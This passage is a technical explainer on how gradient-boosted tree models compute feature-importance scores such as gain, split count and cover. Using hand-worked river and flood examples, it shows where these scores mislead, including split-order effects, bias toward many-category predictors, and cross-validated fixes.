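# Feature importance in gradient-boosted tree models and its limits in environmental prediction

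## How boosted trees predict and what an importance score measures

Gradient-boosted trees are machine-learning models that predict a quantity by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Environmental researchers use them to predict floods, air pollution, crop yields and soil properties from tables of measurements. The software that fits these models usually also gives each input variable a score, called its feature importance. Some readers treat the scores as a description of the model, some as a guide to which variables are worth measuring, and some as evidence about what drives floods or crop yields. How well a score supports each interpretation depends on how the model works and how the software computes the score.

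### From a table to a sum of trees

Each row of the table is a day or a place. One column is the target, the quantity to predict, and the others are predictors (machine-learning papers say "features"), such as rainfall or soil type. A decision tree passes a row through yes/no tests, for example whether more than 15 mm of rain fell, until it reaches an end point called a leaf. Each leaf holds the tree's prediction, which in an ordinary regression tree is the average target of the training rows that landed there. The fitting software builds the tree greedily. It tries every predictor and every cut point, keeps the split that reduces the error most, then does the same inside each branch. It never revises an earlier split.

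A small tree on its own is a crude predictor, since it can output only as many different values as it has leaves. Boosting adds many of them together. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out the procedure that today's software still follows. For squared error it runs like this:

1. Predict the mean of the target for every row: $F_0 = \bar y$.
2. Compute each row's residual, the part of the target that the model so far has not predicted: $r_i = y_i - F_{m-1}(x_i)$.
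3. Fit a small tree $h_m$ to the residuals.
4. Add a shrunken copy of that tree to the model: $F_m = F_{m-1} + \nu h_m$, where $\nu$, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when further trees no longer help on data kept out of training.

The word "gradient" comes from a more general version of this method, in which each tree fits the negative gradient of the loss, the direction in which changing the prediction reduces the loss fastest. For squared error, that direction is the residual. With absolute error, each tree fits only the signs of the residuals, so one extreme flood reading cannot dominate the fit.

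### Two rounds by hand

Here are four invented days on a small river.

| Day | Rainfall (mm) | Soil moisture (%) | River flow (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 38 | 26 |
| C | 24 | 22 | 34 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 50 |

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose every tree has one split with at least two rows on each side, and $\nu$ is 0.5. Each predictor then has only one possible cut. Cutting rainfall at 15 mm separates A and B from C and D, and cutting soil moisture at 30% separates A and C from B and D.

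The mean flow is 30, so the residuals are −20, −4, 4 and 20, and their squares add up to 832. A cut on rainfall gives leaf averages of −12 and +12 and reduces the squared error to 256. A cut on soil moisture gives −8 and +8 and reduces it only to 576, so the tree uses the rainfall cut. The model adds half of each leaf value to its prediction, which lowers the prediction for A and B to 24 and raises it for C and D to 36.

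The second tree is fitted to the remaining errors, which are −14, 2, −2 and 14. Soil moisture now gives a better split than rainfall, with a total squared error of 144 instead of 256, because the first tree has already removed half of the pattern that rainfall can explain. The leaf averages are −8 and +8, and the model adds half of each to its predictions.

| Day | Flow | Start | Residual | After tree 1 | Residual | After tree 2 | Residual |
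|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | −20 | 24 | −14 | 20 | −10 |
| B | 26 | 30 | −4 | 24 | 2 | 28 | −2 |
| C | 34 | 30 | 4 | 36 | −2 | 32 | 2 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 20 | 36 | 14 | 40 | 10 |

The model now starts from 30, adds 6 if more than 15 mm of rain fell and subtracts 6 otherwise, then adds 4 if soil moisture exceeds 30% and subtracts 4 otherwise. The second tree used soil moisture only because of the errors the first tree left, so a score that adds up the improvement from each split also depends on the order of the trees.

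Three more rounds reduce the squared error on these four days from 208 to 100, then 52, then 25, and further rounds would bring it closer to zero. This low training error is weak evidence of how well the model would predict a new day. Day E, which was not used in training, had 30 mm of rain, soil moisture of 35% and a flow of 42. Starting from the mean, the predictions for E are 30, 36, 40, 43, 45 and 46.5. The error shrinks up to the third tree and then grows, because E falls on the same side of both cuts as day D, and every further tree moves the prediction for E closer to D's flow of 50. The model has begun to overfit, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of its training rows.

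Data that play the role of day E are called held-out data. In practice an analyst holds out hundreds or thousands of rows, tracks the error on them as trees are added, and keeps the number of trees that gave the lowest error. Cross-validation makes better use of the rows in a small table. The analyst divides them into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Accuracy measured on rows that helped choose the number of trees looks slightly better than it is, so careful analysts keep another set for the final test. In his simulations, Friedman trained on 5,000 rows, chose the number of trees on 2,500 others and measured accuracy on 5,000 new ones.

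### The settings, and how a random forest differs

A lower learning rate generally requires more trees. Friedman simulated 5,000 noisy observations of a function of ten predictors and expressed the error as a fraction of the error from always predicting one constant. With no shrinkage ($\nu = 1$), the best model had 15 trees and an error of 0.48. At $\nu = 0.125$, it had 146 trees and an error of 0.32. At $\nu = 0.03$, it had 855 trees and did no better. At the time, Friedman called the reason small steps help so much a "mystery". In ecology, Elith, Leathwick and Hastie (2008) illustrate the method in *A working guide to boosted regression trees* with 1,000 trees, each multiplied by 0.005 before the sum, and point out that the early trees reduce the error more than the late ones.

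Tree depth limits which predictors can act together. Heavy rain on saturated ground may raise a river by more than the two would separately, and a model can represent such an interaction only if a single tree tests both. A tree with $J$ leaves can combine at most $J-1$ predictors, so the one-split trees above can only add separate effects. Friedman tried five tree sizes on 100 randomly generated functions. On average, two-leaf trees had errors 23.2% above those of the best size for each function, compared with 2.4% for six-leaf trees and 3.7% for 21-leaf trees. Two-leaf trees still gave the best model for eight of the functions, presumably ones with little interaction.

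Boosting software can also train each tree on a random subset of the rows or columns, and some programs draw a new set of columns at every split. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper behind one of the most popular boosting programs, reports from user feedback that sampling columns prevents overfitting even better than sampling rows. Column sampling also affects importance scores. If the first tree above had drawn only the soil-moisture column, it would have had to split on soil moisture, and that predictor would have been credited with whatever the split achieved.

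Chen and Guestrin borrowed column sampling from the random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. A forest also combines many trees, but each one predicts the target itself instead of correcting earlier trees. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of rows, with a random choice of columns at each split, and the forest averages their outputs. The trees are usually deep, and there is no learning rate. Much of the evidence on importance scores in environmental work comes from forests. It carries over fairly directly to boosting when the score depends only on a model's inputs and outputs, but less directly when the score comes from the splits, because the later trees in a boosted model are fitted to the errors that earlier trees left.

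Breiman, Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone, whose 1984 book established this kind of tree, also proposed crediting each predictor with the error reductions at its splits. Friedman extended the idea to boosting as "relative influence". Ideally, Friedman wrote, influence would measure how steeply the prediction changes with a predictor, but a tree's output moves in steps and has no slope, so the credit at the splits serves as a substitute. Friedman described the argument for this substitute as purely heuristic. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023) note in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* that split-based scores have become a routine way to explain boosted models, and they list climate science among the fields that use such models.

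### Three questions behind one score

Someone who sees a high score for soil moisture may want to know how much the fitted model relies on it (reliance), how much it improves prediction (predictive value), or how the river would respond if someone changed it, for example by draining the fields (effect). Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish the three by defining what a score of zero would mean for each.

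Reliance depends only on the fitted function $f$. It is zero if changing the predictor while holding the others fixed never changes the prediction. Its size can be measured as the largest gap $|f(x) - f(x')|$ between the predictions for two inputs that differ only in that predictor. In the two-tree river model, the gap is 12 for rainfall and 8 for soil moisture, and both can be calculated without river data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, tie reliance to accuracy instead. They make the predictor uninformative, leave the model unchanged, and divide the new error by the old one. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the error doubles. They prefer the term "model reliance" to "importance" because it keeps attention on the model, and they stress that two models can predict almost equally well while relying on different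 predictors.

Predictive value compares the best models with and without the predictor. In Raskutti and colleagues' notation it is

$$R^*_{-j} - R^*,$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest expected error that any model of a chosen kind can reach with all the predictors, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest it can reach without predictor $j$. The chosen kind matters. Suppose that a crop's yield depends on the square of temperature, measured from some optimum, and that the table has one column for temperature and one for its square. A linear model needs the squared column. A more flexible model can build the curve from temperature alone and loses nothing without it. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, draw a further line between value to a given learning algorithm, trained on samples of a given size, and value to the best possible predictor, which analysts can only approximate with the strongest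 model they can build.

The effect of a predictor $X_j$ on an outcome $Y$ is a property of the world, not of any model. It is zero if the distribution of outcomes $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x))$ is the same for every $x$, where "do" means that someone sets the predictor to $x$ rather than observing that value.

The three can differ even in very simple cases, and Raskutti and colleagues give several that translate easily to a river. Suppose two rain gauges always give the same reading and the model averages them, $f = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$. Either gauge could be removed without any loss of accuracy, so each has a predictive value of zero. The model still relies on both, since $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(2,0) = 1$. The input $(2,0)$ never occurs in the data, so the data cannot determine how to divide the credit. In another case, rain in the hills raises the water level at an upstream station,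 and that level determines the flow downstream. Once the table contains the level, rainfall adds nothing to the prediction, even though more rain would increase the flow.

The opposite case, a feature that predicts the outcome without affecting it, is common. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) fits a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals, using 12 predictors, most of them about weather and the calendar. The forest explained 90% of the variation in test data. The paper scores the predictors both by shuffling one column at a time while keeping the forest fixed, which is close to a measure of reliance, and by refitting the forest without the column, which is closer to predictive value. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 were in the top six both times, but in different orders.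 The orders can differ without an error in either method, because the two methods measure different things. The day count has no effect of its own on rentals, but it probably stands in for the growth of the rental scheme.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a predictor's values are assigned at random, the predictor is unrelated to the outcome exactly when changing it would have no effect. The proof also requires that every value of interest be possible and that the recorded outcome be the one that setting the value would have produced. A field trial that assigns fertiliser to plots at random can meet these conditions. Rainfall, elevation and soil type result from other causes instead of random assignment, so Burk and colleagues' warning that importance does not imply a causal effect applies fully to them.

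### Local and global importance

Scores also differ in scope. A local score explains one prediction, while a global score describes a model over a whole dataset or, more ambitiously, the process that produced the data. After two trees, the model's prediction for day E is 40, which is 10 above the mean. Local scores attribute 6 of that 10 to rainfall and 4 to soil moisture. The split is obvious here because each tree uses a single predictor. When deeper trees combine predictors, dividing the prediction among those predictors requires a rule.

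A global score may average the sizes of such contributions, or it may measure how much the error over the whole dataset rises when the model loses the predictor's information. The two kinds of score can disagree about the same model. In an overfitted model, a predictor can change the predictions a lot without making them more accurate on held-out days.

Local and global scores can also differ even without overfitting. A predictor that the model never uses is irrelevant to every prediction, but one that is irrelevant to a particular prediction may still matter to others. For example, a flood model might test soil moisture only on days with more than 15 mm of rain, so soil moisture has no effect on the forecast on drier days. If a year has only twenty days above that threshold, averaging over all days gives soil moisture a small global score, even if it decides the forecast on every day when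 the river might flood.

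## Gain and split-count scores

The oldest importance scores either reuse the loss reductions that a boosting program calculates when it chooses its splits or count the splits. They take almost no extra computation, so they are often the first scores a user sees.

### The gain of a single split

Chen and Guestrin derive the calculation for a wide class of loss functions. For each row $i$ of the table, XGBoost computes the slope of the loss at the current prediction, $g_i$, and its curvature, $h_i$. These are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction. If the next tree adds $w$ to the prediction, the loss for that row changes by approximately

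$$g_i w + \tfrac12 h_i w^2.$$

All rows in a leaf receive the same $w$, so the program only needs the leaf's sums of slopes and curvatures, $G$ and $H$. XGBoost also adds two penalties: a fixed cost $\gamma$ for each leaf, and $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, which discourages large leaf values. One leaf then contributes

$$Gw + \tfrac12 (H+\lambda)w^2 + \gamma.$$

This is lowest at $w^* = -G/(H+\lambda)$, where it equals $-\tfrac12 G^2/(H+\lambda) + \gamma$. A split replaces one leaf with a left and a right one. Its gain is the old leaf's contribution minus those of the two new leaves. With $S$ short for a leaf's $G^2/(H+\lambda)$, that comes to

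$$\text{gain} = \tfrac12\left(S_{\text{left}} + S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{old}}\right) - \gamma.$$

The $\gamma$ at the end is the penalty for adding one more leaf. According to XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, a split is not worth adding if it reduces the loss by less than $\gamma$. To find the best cut on rainfall, the program sorts the rows by rainfall and moves them one at a time from the right group to the left, updating the sums after each move. A single pass therefore gives the gain of every possible cut.

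For the squared error $(y_i - \hat y_i)^2$, the slope is $-2r_i$, where $r_i$ is the residual, and the curvature is 2. Write $R$ for the sum of the residuals in a group of $n$ rows, and set both penalties to zero. The best leaf value becomes $R/n$, the average residual, and the gain becomes

$$\frac{R_L^2}{n_L} + \frac{R_R^2}{n_R} - \frac{R^2}{n}.$$

The squared error of a group around its own average is $\sum r_i^2 - R^2/n$. Subtracting the errors of the two new groups from the error of the old one cancels the $\sum r_i^2$ terms and leaves the same expression. Without penalties, the gain is therefore exactly the drop in squared error, which is the definition *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (Adler and Painsky, 2021) uses for ordinary regression trees.

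The first tree of the river model provides a simple check of the gain formula. The rainfall split puts residuals of −20 and −4 on one side and 4 and 20 on the other, so the gain is $24^2/2 + 24^2/2 = 576$. This equals the drop in squared error, from 832 to 256. With $\lambda = 1$, each $R^2/n$ becomes $R^2/(n+\tfrac12)$, and the gain falls to about 461. The penalty reduces the term for a two-row leaf by 20% but the term for a 200-row leaf by only about 0.25%, so it mainly lowers the gain of splits that isolate a few rows.

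For other losses the gain is an approximation. Suppose a model predicts whether a street floods, and ten rows with a predicted probability of 0.5 reach a leaf. Eight of them flooded. For the usual logistic loss, each row's slope is the probability minus the outcome (1 if flooded, 0 if not) and its curvature is $p(1-p)$. Summing over the ten rows gives $G = -3$ and $H = 2.5$. The formula gives an improvement of 1.8, while the true improvement from adding $w^* = 1.2$ to the log-odds is 1.90.

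Missing readings, which are common in environmental tables, also affect the gain. XGBoost tries each cut twice, once with the incomplete rows on the left and once with them on the right, and keeps the better version. The gain includes those rows, so if a river gauge tends to fail during floods, its gaps can add to its gain, along with its readings.

### From splits to scores

Four quantities turn the splits into a score for each predictor:

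- **Total gain** is the sum of the gains of all splits on the predictor, over all trees. This is the usual meaning of "gain importance".
- **Average gain** is the total gain divided by the number of those splits.
- **Split count** is the number of splits on the predictor.
- **Cover** is the number of training rows that reach those splits, either in total or as an average per split.

After five rounds, the river model has split on rainfall in trees 1, 3 and 5, with gains of 576, 144 and 36. It has split on soil moisture in trees 2 and 4, with gains of 256 and 64. Every split involves all four rows.

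| Score | Rainfall | Soil moisture | Rainfall's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 756 | 320 | 70% |
| Average gain | 252 | 160 | 61% |
| Split count | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Total cover | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Average cover | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The total gains add up to 1,076, although the model started with a squared error of only 832. The program calculates each gain as if the model added the whole tree, but the model adds only a fraction $\nu$ of it, the learning rate. For squared error, the loss then falls by $\nu(2-\nu)$ times the gain, which is three quarters of the gain here. At a learning rate of 0.1, the default for *GradientBoostingRegressor* in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, the loss falls by 19% of the gain. The rest of the pattern stays in the residuals, and the gains of later trees count it again. Total gain therefore doesn't measure the amount of error removed, and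 only the shares mean much.

Split count gives the 576-point split in the first tree the same weight as the 36-point split in the fifth, so it favors predictors that the model uses for many small corrections. Average gain is biased against those predictors because each small split lowers the average. Rainfall's average fell from 576 after one tree to 360 after three and 252 after five as the model added smaller splits on rainfall. A yes/no predictor such as the presence of a dam, which can split any given branch only once, may have a much higher average gain than temperature even if temperature's total gain is far larger.

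### What each program reports

The default feature importance score differs from program to program, and sometimes between functions of the same program.

| Program | Default score | Meaning of "gain" |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, `get_score` in Python | Split count, called "weight" | Average gain |
| XGBoost, `feature_importances_` in Python | Average gain | Average gain |
| XGBoost in R | Share of total gain, with cover and share of splits beside it | Share of total gain |
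| LightGBM | Split count, called "split" | Total gain |
| CatBoost | Change in predictions | Not offered |
| scikit-learn, GradientBoosting models | Share of total gain, called impurity-based importance | Not offered |
| scikit-learn, HistGradientBoosting models | None | Not offered |

XGBoost's *Python API Reference* defines all five scores in the river table, and MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python* notes that the two ways of getting them in Python have different defaults. On the five-tree river model, these defaults would give rainfall 60% and 61% of the credit, but on real data they can rank predictors differently. `get_score` also leaves out any predictor that no tree uses, so it may list fewer predictors than the model was given. XGBoost's R package avoids some of the confusion by printing three scores side by side.

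LightGBM, a boosting program from Microsoft, uses "gain" for the total, so "gain" plots from LightGBM and XGBoost's Python package show different quantities. The description "feature importance from XGBoost" alone does not identify which score was used.

CatBoost, another popular boosting program, takes a different approach. CatBoost's *Feature importance* gives the default score for everything except ranking tasks as a sum over trees and over pairs of leaves on opposite sides of a test on the predictor:

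$$\sum (v_1 - \bar v)^2 c_1 + (v_2 - \bar v)^2 c_2,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the leaf values, $c_1$ and $c_2$ the numbers of rows in the leaves, and $\bar v$ the weighted average of the two values. CatBoost then rescales the scores to add up to 100. The formula contains no loss and no target, so it measures how far the predictor moves the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate. For ranking models, CatBoost defaults to an estimate of how much the loss would change without the predictor, which can be negative.

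scikit-learn's older boosting models add up the reductions in impurity, which for a regression tree is the squared error within a branch. In 2017 a user on the library's mailing list reported that R's gbm package and scikit-learn had produced fairly similar models but "rather distinct" importance plots. Schreiber (2017), in *impurity criterion in gradient boosted regression trees*, replied that scikit-learn's score was indeed based on impurity. The newer HistGradientBoosting models have no built-in score at all. When Tsvika, in *HistGradientBoostingClassifier Features importance*, asked about this on a course forum, a developer answered that the team had left it out because impurity-based scores are known to be biased, and recommended permutation importance instead.

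### Two trees that get the order wrong

A well-known pair of small trees shows a problem that is not obvious from these definitions. The original example, published in 2018, uses fever and cough as predictors. The version below replaces fever with wet soil and cough with heavy rain, and predicts a flood-risk score. The four combinations of wet soil and heavy rain are equally common, and the predictions match the training data exactly.

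| Soil | Rain | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Light | 0 | 0 |
| Dry | Heavy | 0 | 10 |
| Wet | Light | 0 | 0 |
| Wet | Heavy | 80 | 90 |

Tree A predicts 80 when the soil is wet and the rain is heavy, and 0 otherwise. Tree B does the same but adds 10 whenever the rain is heavy. Rain matters more in B because heavy rain raises the prediction by 10 on dry soil and 90 on wet soil, compared with 0 and 80 in A. Soil wetness has the same effect in both trees, 80 under heavy rain and 0 under light rain.

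Tree A splits on soil first. The average of its four values is 20 and their squared error is 4,800. The soil split leaves a squared error of 3,200, all of it on the wet side, so its gain is 1,600. The rain split on the wet side removes the remaining 3,200. Tree B splits on rain first, which reduces the squared error from 5,700 to 3,200, a gain of 2,500. The soil split below it removes the remaining 3,200. Rain's gain falls from 3,200 in A to 2,500 in B, and its share falls from 67% to 44%, although the predictions in B depend on rain more. The ranking within B is also wrong, because soil gets 56% of the gain but affects the prediction less. Rain changes the prediction by 10 or 90, depending on soil, while soil changes it by 0 or 80, depending on rain.

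Split count fails in the same way. If every path through a tree tests both predictors, even where the lower test changes nothing, A has one split on soil and two on rain, while B has two on soil and one on rain. Rain's share of the splits drops from 67% in A to 33% in B. If the program skips the useless tests, each tree has one split on each predictor, so the counts are the same for A and B.

The problem is that either tree could test the predictors in the opposite order and make exactly the same predictions, but with different gains.

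| Predictions | Rain's gain if soil comes first | Rain's gain if rain comes first |
|---|---|---|
| As in tree A | 3,200 (67%) | 1,600 (33%) |
| As in tree B | 4,100 (72%) | 2,500 (44%) |

Within each column, rain's gain is higher in B than in A, as it should be. It falls between the two trees only because they split on the predictors in a different order. The order in A is arbitrary, since a first split on either predictor has a gain of 1,600. The program's tie-breaking rule would therefore decide which of two interchangeable predictors gets twice the credit of the other.

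The squared error in each tree has three parts: what rain explains by itself, what soil explains by itself, and their interaction, which neither explains without the other. In A each part is 1,600, and in B they are 2,500, 1,600 and 1,600. The upper split's gain is its own predictor's part, while the lower split's gain is its predictor's part plus the whole interaction. The program puts the predictor with the larger separate effect on top, so the weaker predictor is credited with the interaction. With two yes/no predictors and equally common cases, the ranking is wrong whenever the interaction is larger than the difference between the separate effects, as in B, where the interaction is 1,600 and the difference is 900.

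If the predictors did not interact, the order of the splits would make no difference, but interactions such as rain on saturated ground are common in environmental data. In an extreme case, a crop does well on sandy soil in wet years and on clay in dry years, with the two effects perfectly balanced. Neither soil type nor rainfall reduces the error by itself, so a first split on either has zero gain. A greedy program may then not split at all, and both predictors score zero even though together they determine the yield. XGBoost warns of such failures, which come from considering one predictor at a time. Real data are rarely perfectly balanced, so the program usually does split, but the upper split may have almost no gain.

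In a model with hundreds of trees, the order of splits varies from tree to tree, especially if each tree is trained on only some of the columns, so part of the distortion probably cancels out. Some can remain, because a predictor with a strong separate effect tends to be near the top of many trees.

The example also illustrates a requirement that researchers call consistency. If a model changes so that its predictions respond to a predictor at least as strongly as before in every case, as they do to rain when B replaces A, a consistent method never lowers that predictor's score. Total gain and split count are both inconsistent. For the case with wet soil and heavy rain, SHAP values give heavy rain a credit of 30 in A and 35 in B. CatBoost's default score for rain also rises. As Adler and Painsky describe, CatBoost's trees use the same predictor for every test at a given level, so the program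 can compare leaves that differ only in rain or only in soil. Applied to these two trees, its formula gives rain 50% in A and 56% in B, whichever predictor comes first. This one example does not show that CatBoost's score is always consistent.

### Where these scores are useful

Adler and Painsky describe gain, cover and split count as simple, quick to compute and often in agreement with other importance measures. The scores are a by-product of training, so an analyst with several hundred columns of weather, soil and satellite data can rank them all without making extra predictions. That is good enough for a first screening, in which the analyst drops the columns that earn almost no gain, retrains the model, and checks that the error on held-out data has not risen. The check matters because a column with little gain may still contribute through interactions.

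The scores can also expose mistakes in the training data. If one column accounts for 95% of the gain in a flood model, it may reveal the outcome, as a water level recorded after the flood began would. Total gain is usually the best score for such checks, since split count gives small corrections too much weight and average gain falls when the model uses a predictor more.

None of these scores can settle the order of two predictors that score similarly, for the reason the two small trees show. A positive score is also weak evidence that a predictor is useful. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without penalties, a split's gain on the training data is never negative, even for a predictor unrelated to the target. A split count of zero is more informative, because the model does not rely on a predictor that no tree tests. That predictor may still carry information about the target, though. If two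 rain gauges have identical readings, for example, the trees may use only one.

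## Why gain credits predictors that carry no information

Almost any boosted model will give a positive gain importance to a column of random numbers added to a flood dataset. This happens because the program measures each gain on the same rows it used to choose the split, and because a column with many distinct values gives the model more ways to fit noise.

### The gain of a useless split

Zhang and colleagues show that a split's gain is never negative. Giving both sides of the split the old leaf's value would leave the training loss unchanged, so the best pair of values can never do worse than the best single value. Zhang and colleagues add that the gain is zero only when both sides have the same best value, which almost never happens with real measurements. The penalties $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ can make the gain negative, but they apply to useful and useless predictors alike.

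The average size of this unearned gain follows from the squared-error formula, in which each group of $n$ rows contributes $R^2/n$, or $n$ times its squared average residual. Suppose the residuals in a leaf are noise with variance $\sigma^2$ around a true average $\mu$. The square of the average of $n$ residuals exceeds $\mu^2$ by $\sigma^2/n$ on average, so each group's term is too large by $\sigma^2$ on average. The formula adds the terms of two new groups and subtracts that of the old one, so a split that achieves nothing has an expected gain of $\sigma^2$. Zhang and colleagues write this as $\sigma^2/2n$ because they average the loss over the rows and halve it.

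The expected gain from noise does not depend on the number of rows, whereas the gain from a real effect grows with it. If a yes/no predictor divides $n$ rows in half and shifts the target by $d$, its expected gain is $nd^2/4 + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the part due to noise. Noise is therefore a small part of the gain near the top of a tree grown on a large table, and a much bigger part in a branch with 30 rows.

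### The best of many cuts

The expected gain of $\sigma^2$ applies to a single cut chosen in advance, but boosting programs search for the best one. If the noise is normally distributed, a cut chosen in advance has a 5% chance of a gain above $3.84\sigma^2$. The best of ten independent cuts exceeds that level 40% of the time, and the best of a hundred does so 99% of the time.

Cuts on a continuous predictor are far from independent. Moving a rainfall threshold from 15.0 to 15.2 mm transfers only a few rows, so a thousand possible cuts amount to far fewer separate tries. A categorical predictor gives the program more freedom, because the program can put any set of soil classes on one side. Adler and Painsky note that a program need not try every grouping. It can find the best one by sorting the $K$ classes by their average target and testing the $K-1$ cuts along that order. This saves time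 but doesn't reduce the categorical predictor's advantage, because the result is the same as trying every grouping.

A rough calculation shows how large the advantage is. Suppose someone assigns $K$ soil codes to $n$ rows at random, in equal numbers. The class averages then scatter with variance $K\sigma^2/n$, purely by chance. The program puts roughly the upper half of the classes on one side and the lower half on the other. The upper half of a normal distribution lies on average 0.80 standard deviations above the center, so the gain is about

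$$n \times 0.80^2 \times \frac{K\sigma^2}{n} \approx 0.64\,K\sigma^2.$$

The best gain from a useless column does not depend on the number of rows. It is $\sigma^2$ for a yes/no column, about $6\sigma^2$ for a code with 10 classes, and about $64\sigma^2$ for one with 100 classes.

If 1,000 flow records have a noise standard deviation of 10 m³/s and half come from rivers where a dam lowers the flow by 4 m³/s, the dam column has an expected gain of 4,100. A random code with 100 classes has an expected gain of about 6,400, so the program would usually split on the code. Raising $\gamma$ would not help, since any value high enough to block the code would also block the dam. With 10,000 records, the dam's expected gain rises to 40,100 while the code's stays at about 6,400, so the dam correctly ranks above the code.

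Adler and Painsky mention the extreme case of an ID column with a different value in every row, which no other predictor can beat on the training data. By the formula above, with $K = n$, its first cut alone would appear to explain about 64% of the noise.

Zhang and colleagues produced the same reversal in a simulation. Their target was 0.1 times a yes/no predictor plus noise with variance 1. They also gave the model two unrelated predictors, one with six categories and one continuous. Over 1,000 repetitions, both unrelated predictors typically received more gain than the yes/no predictor.

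### What the packages do with random categories

Most early evidence for this bias came from random forests. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that forest scores are unreliable when predictors differ in their scale of measurement or number of categories. Adler and Painsky reused that study's design for boosting. Their tables had 6,000 rows, a yes/no target, one continuous predictor, and four categorical predictors with 10, 20, 50 and 100 equally likely categories. Each model had 100 trees of depth 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, and they averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

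In one version the target was a coin toss, unrelated to every predictor. The predictors with 50 and 100 categories together still received almost 90% of the gain, both in Friedman's original method and in LightGBM. CatBoost's default score also rose with the number of categories, but less steeply.

In the other version, the probability of a "yes" depended on the 10-category predictor. It was 70% for five of the categories and 30% for the other five. An ideal score would give this predictor 100% of the importance. The table shows its share under three kinds of score: gain (for CatBoost, its default score), SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the predictors, and permutation importance, the rise in test error after shuffling a column. The last column is Adler and Painsky's own method.

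| Score | Friedman's method | LightGBM | CatBoost | Cross-validated splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 37% | 42% | 91% | 99.5% |
| SHAP | Not reported | 55.3% | 90.0% | Not reported |
| Permutation, on test data | 95.4% | 95.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The real predictor easily wins the first split, with a squared-error gain of about 240, compared with about 16 for the 100-category predictor in the calculation above. Its low gain shares probably result from what happens later. Below the first split, and in every tree after the real pattern has mostly gone from the residuals, the program keeps choosing among splits that fit noise, and the predictor with the most categories usually wins. Early stopping on held-out data would have removed many of those trees, so a carefully tuned model should show less bias than the model with these fixed settings did.

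The SHAP row shows that changing the score does not fully solve the problem. LightGBM's predictions depend on the random categories, so a score that measures reliance should give them credit. But the categories have no predictive value, and only the test on new rows shows this. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, also finds a bias in SHAP values and attributes it to the use of training rows.

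XGBoost is missing from the table because at the time it needed a separate yes/no column for every category, which made the runs too slow. Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) tested it in a different experiment, reported in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*. They simulated a target that depended on three of six predictors, with true importance shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. The three irrelevant predictors were continuous. With 5,000 rows and low noise, XGBoost gave the irrelevant predictors 2.8% of the importance in total, and SHAP values for the same model gave them 19.7%. With the noise doubled, those figures rose to 9.7% and 31.9%, and XGBoost scored the two weak but real predictors at 4.4% and 5.2%, barely above the 3.6% of the highest-scoring irrelevant one.

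Single trees pruned on validation data assigned almost no importance to the irrelevant predictors. Dunn and colleagues work for Interpretable AI, which sells Optimal Trees, the method that did best in their tests. But ordinary pruned trees did nearly as well in this experiment, so the contrast with XGBoost does not depend on the company's product.

### Choosing the predictor by cross-validation

Adler and Painsky's repair changes how the program picks a predictor for each split:

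1. Divide the rows in the current branch at random into five parts.
2. For each predictor, find the best cut on four parts and measure the error of that cut on the fifth. Repeat until each part has been the test part once, and average the five errors.
3. Split on the predictor with the lowest average error, choosing the final cut with all the rows in the branch.
4. If even the lowest average error is higher than the error without a split, stop and make the branch a leaf.

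A random grouping of 100 categories may appear to predict well on the four parts used to fit it, but this does not carry over to the fifth, so the predictor loses its advantage. In the coin-toss experiment, the method made no splits, and every score was zero. Each test uses a cut fitted to only 80% of the branch's rows, so it slightly understates how well the final cut can perform. Using more parts would reduce this understatement but take longer.

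Adler and Painsky also compared the methods on real requests by Amazon employees for access to company resources. The table has 32,769 rows, and its resource column has 7,518 categories. Friedman's method, LightGBM and CatBoost all gave that column a large score, while the cross-validated method scored it near zero. Friedman's method and LightGBM predicted better without the column, which supports the low score. The evidence from CatBoost is less clear, because it had the lowest error of the four methods on this table, and Adler and Painsky acknowledged in their 2021 preprint that it might benefit from the column. The near-zero score therefore shows how little the cross-validated model used the column, but it is weaker evidence of how useful the column could be.

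In a sample of 30,000 online ad records, one column, the device's internet address, had 25,573 categories, and Friedman's method gave it nearly all the gain. The model overfitted so badly that its log loss, a measure of error for predicted probabilities, was 0.915. Half of the records were clicks, so predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.693.

The repair loses some accuracy. Adler and Painsky call their method competitive, and its error is close to the lowest on most of their ten datasets, but it had the lowest error on only one, a set of insurance claims. Its error was about 7% above LightGBM's on bike rentals and about 16% above the best method's on two sets of house prices. The comparison used the same fixed settings for every method, and on several datasets the differences are smaller than the variation between test folds.

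### Re-estimating the gain on other rows

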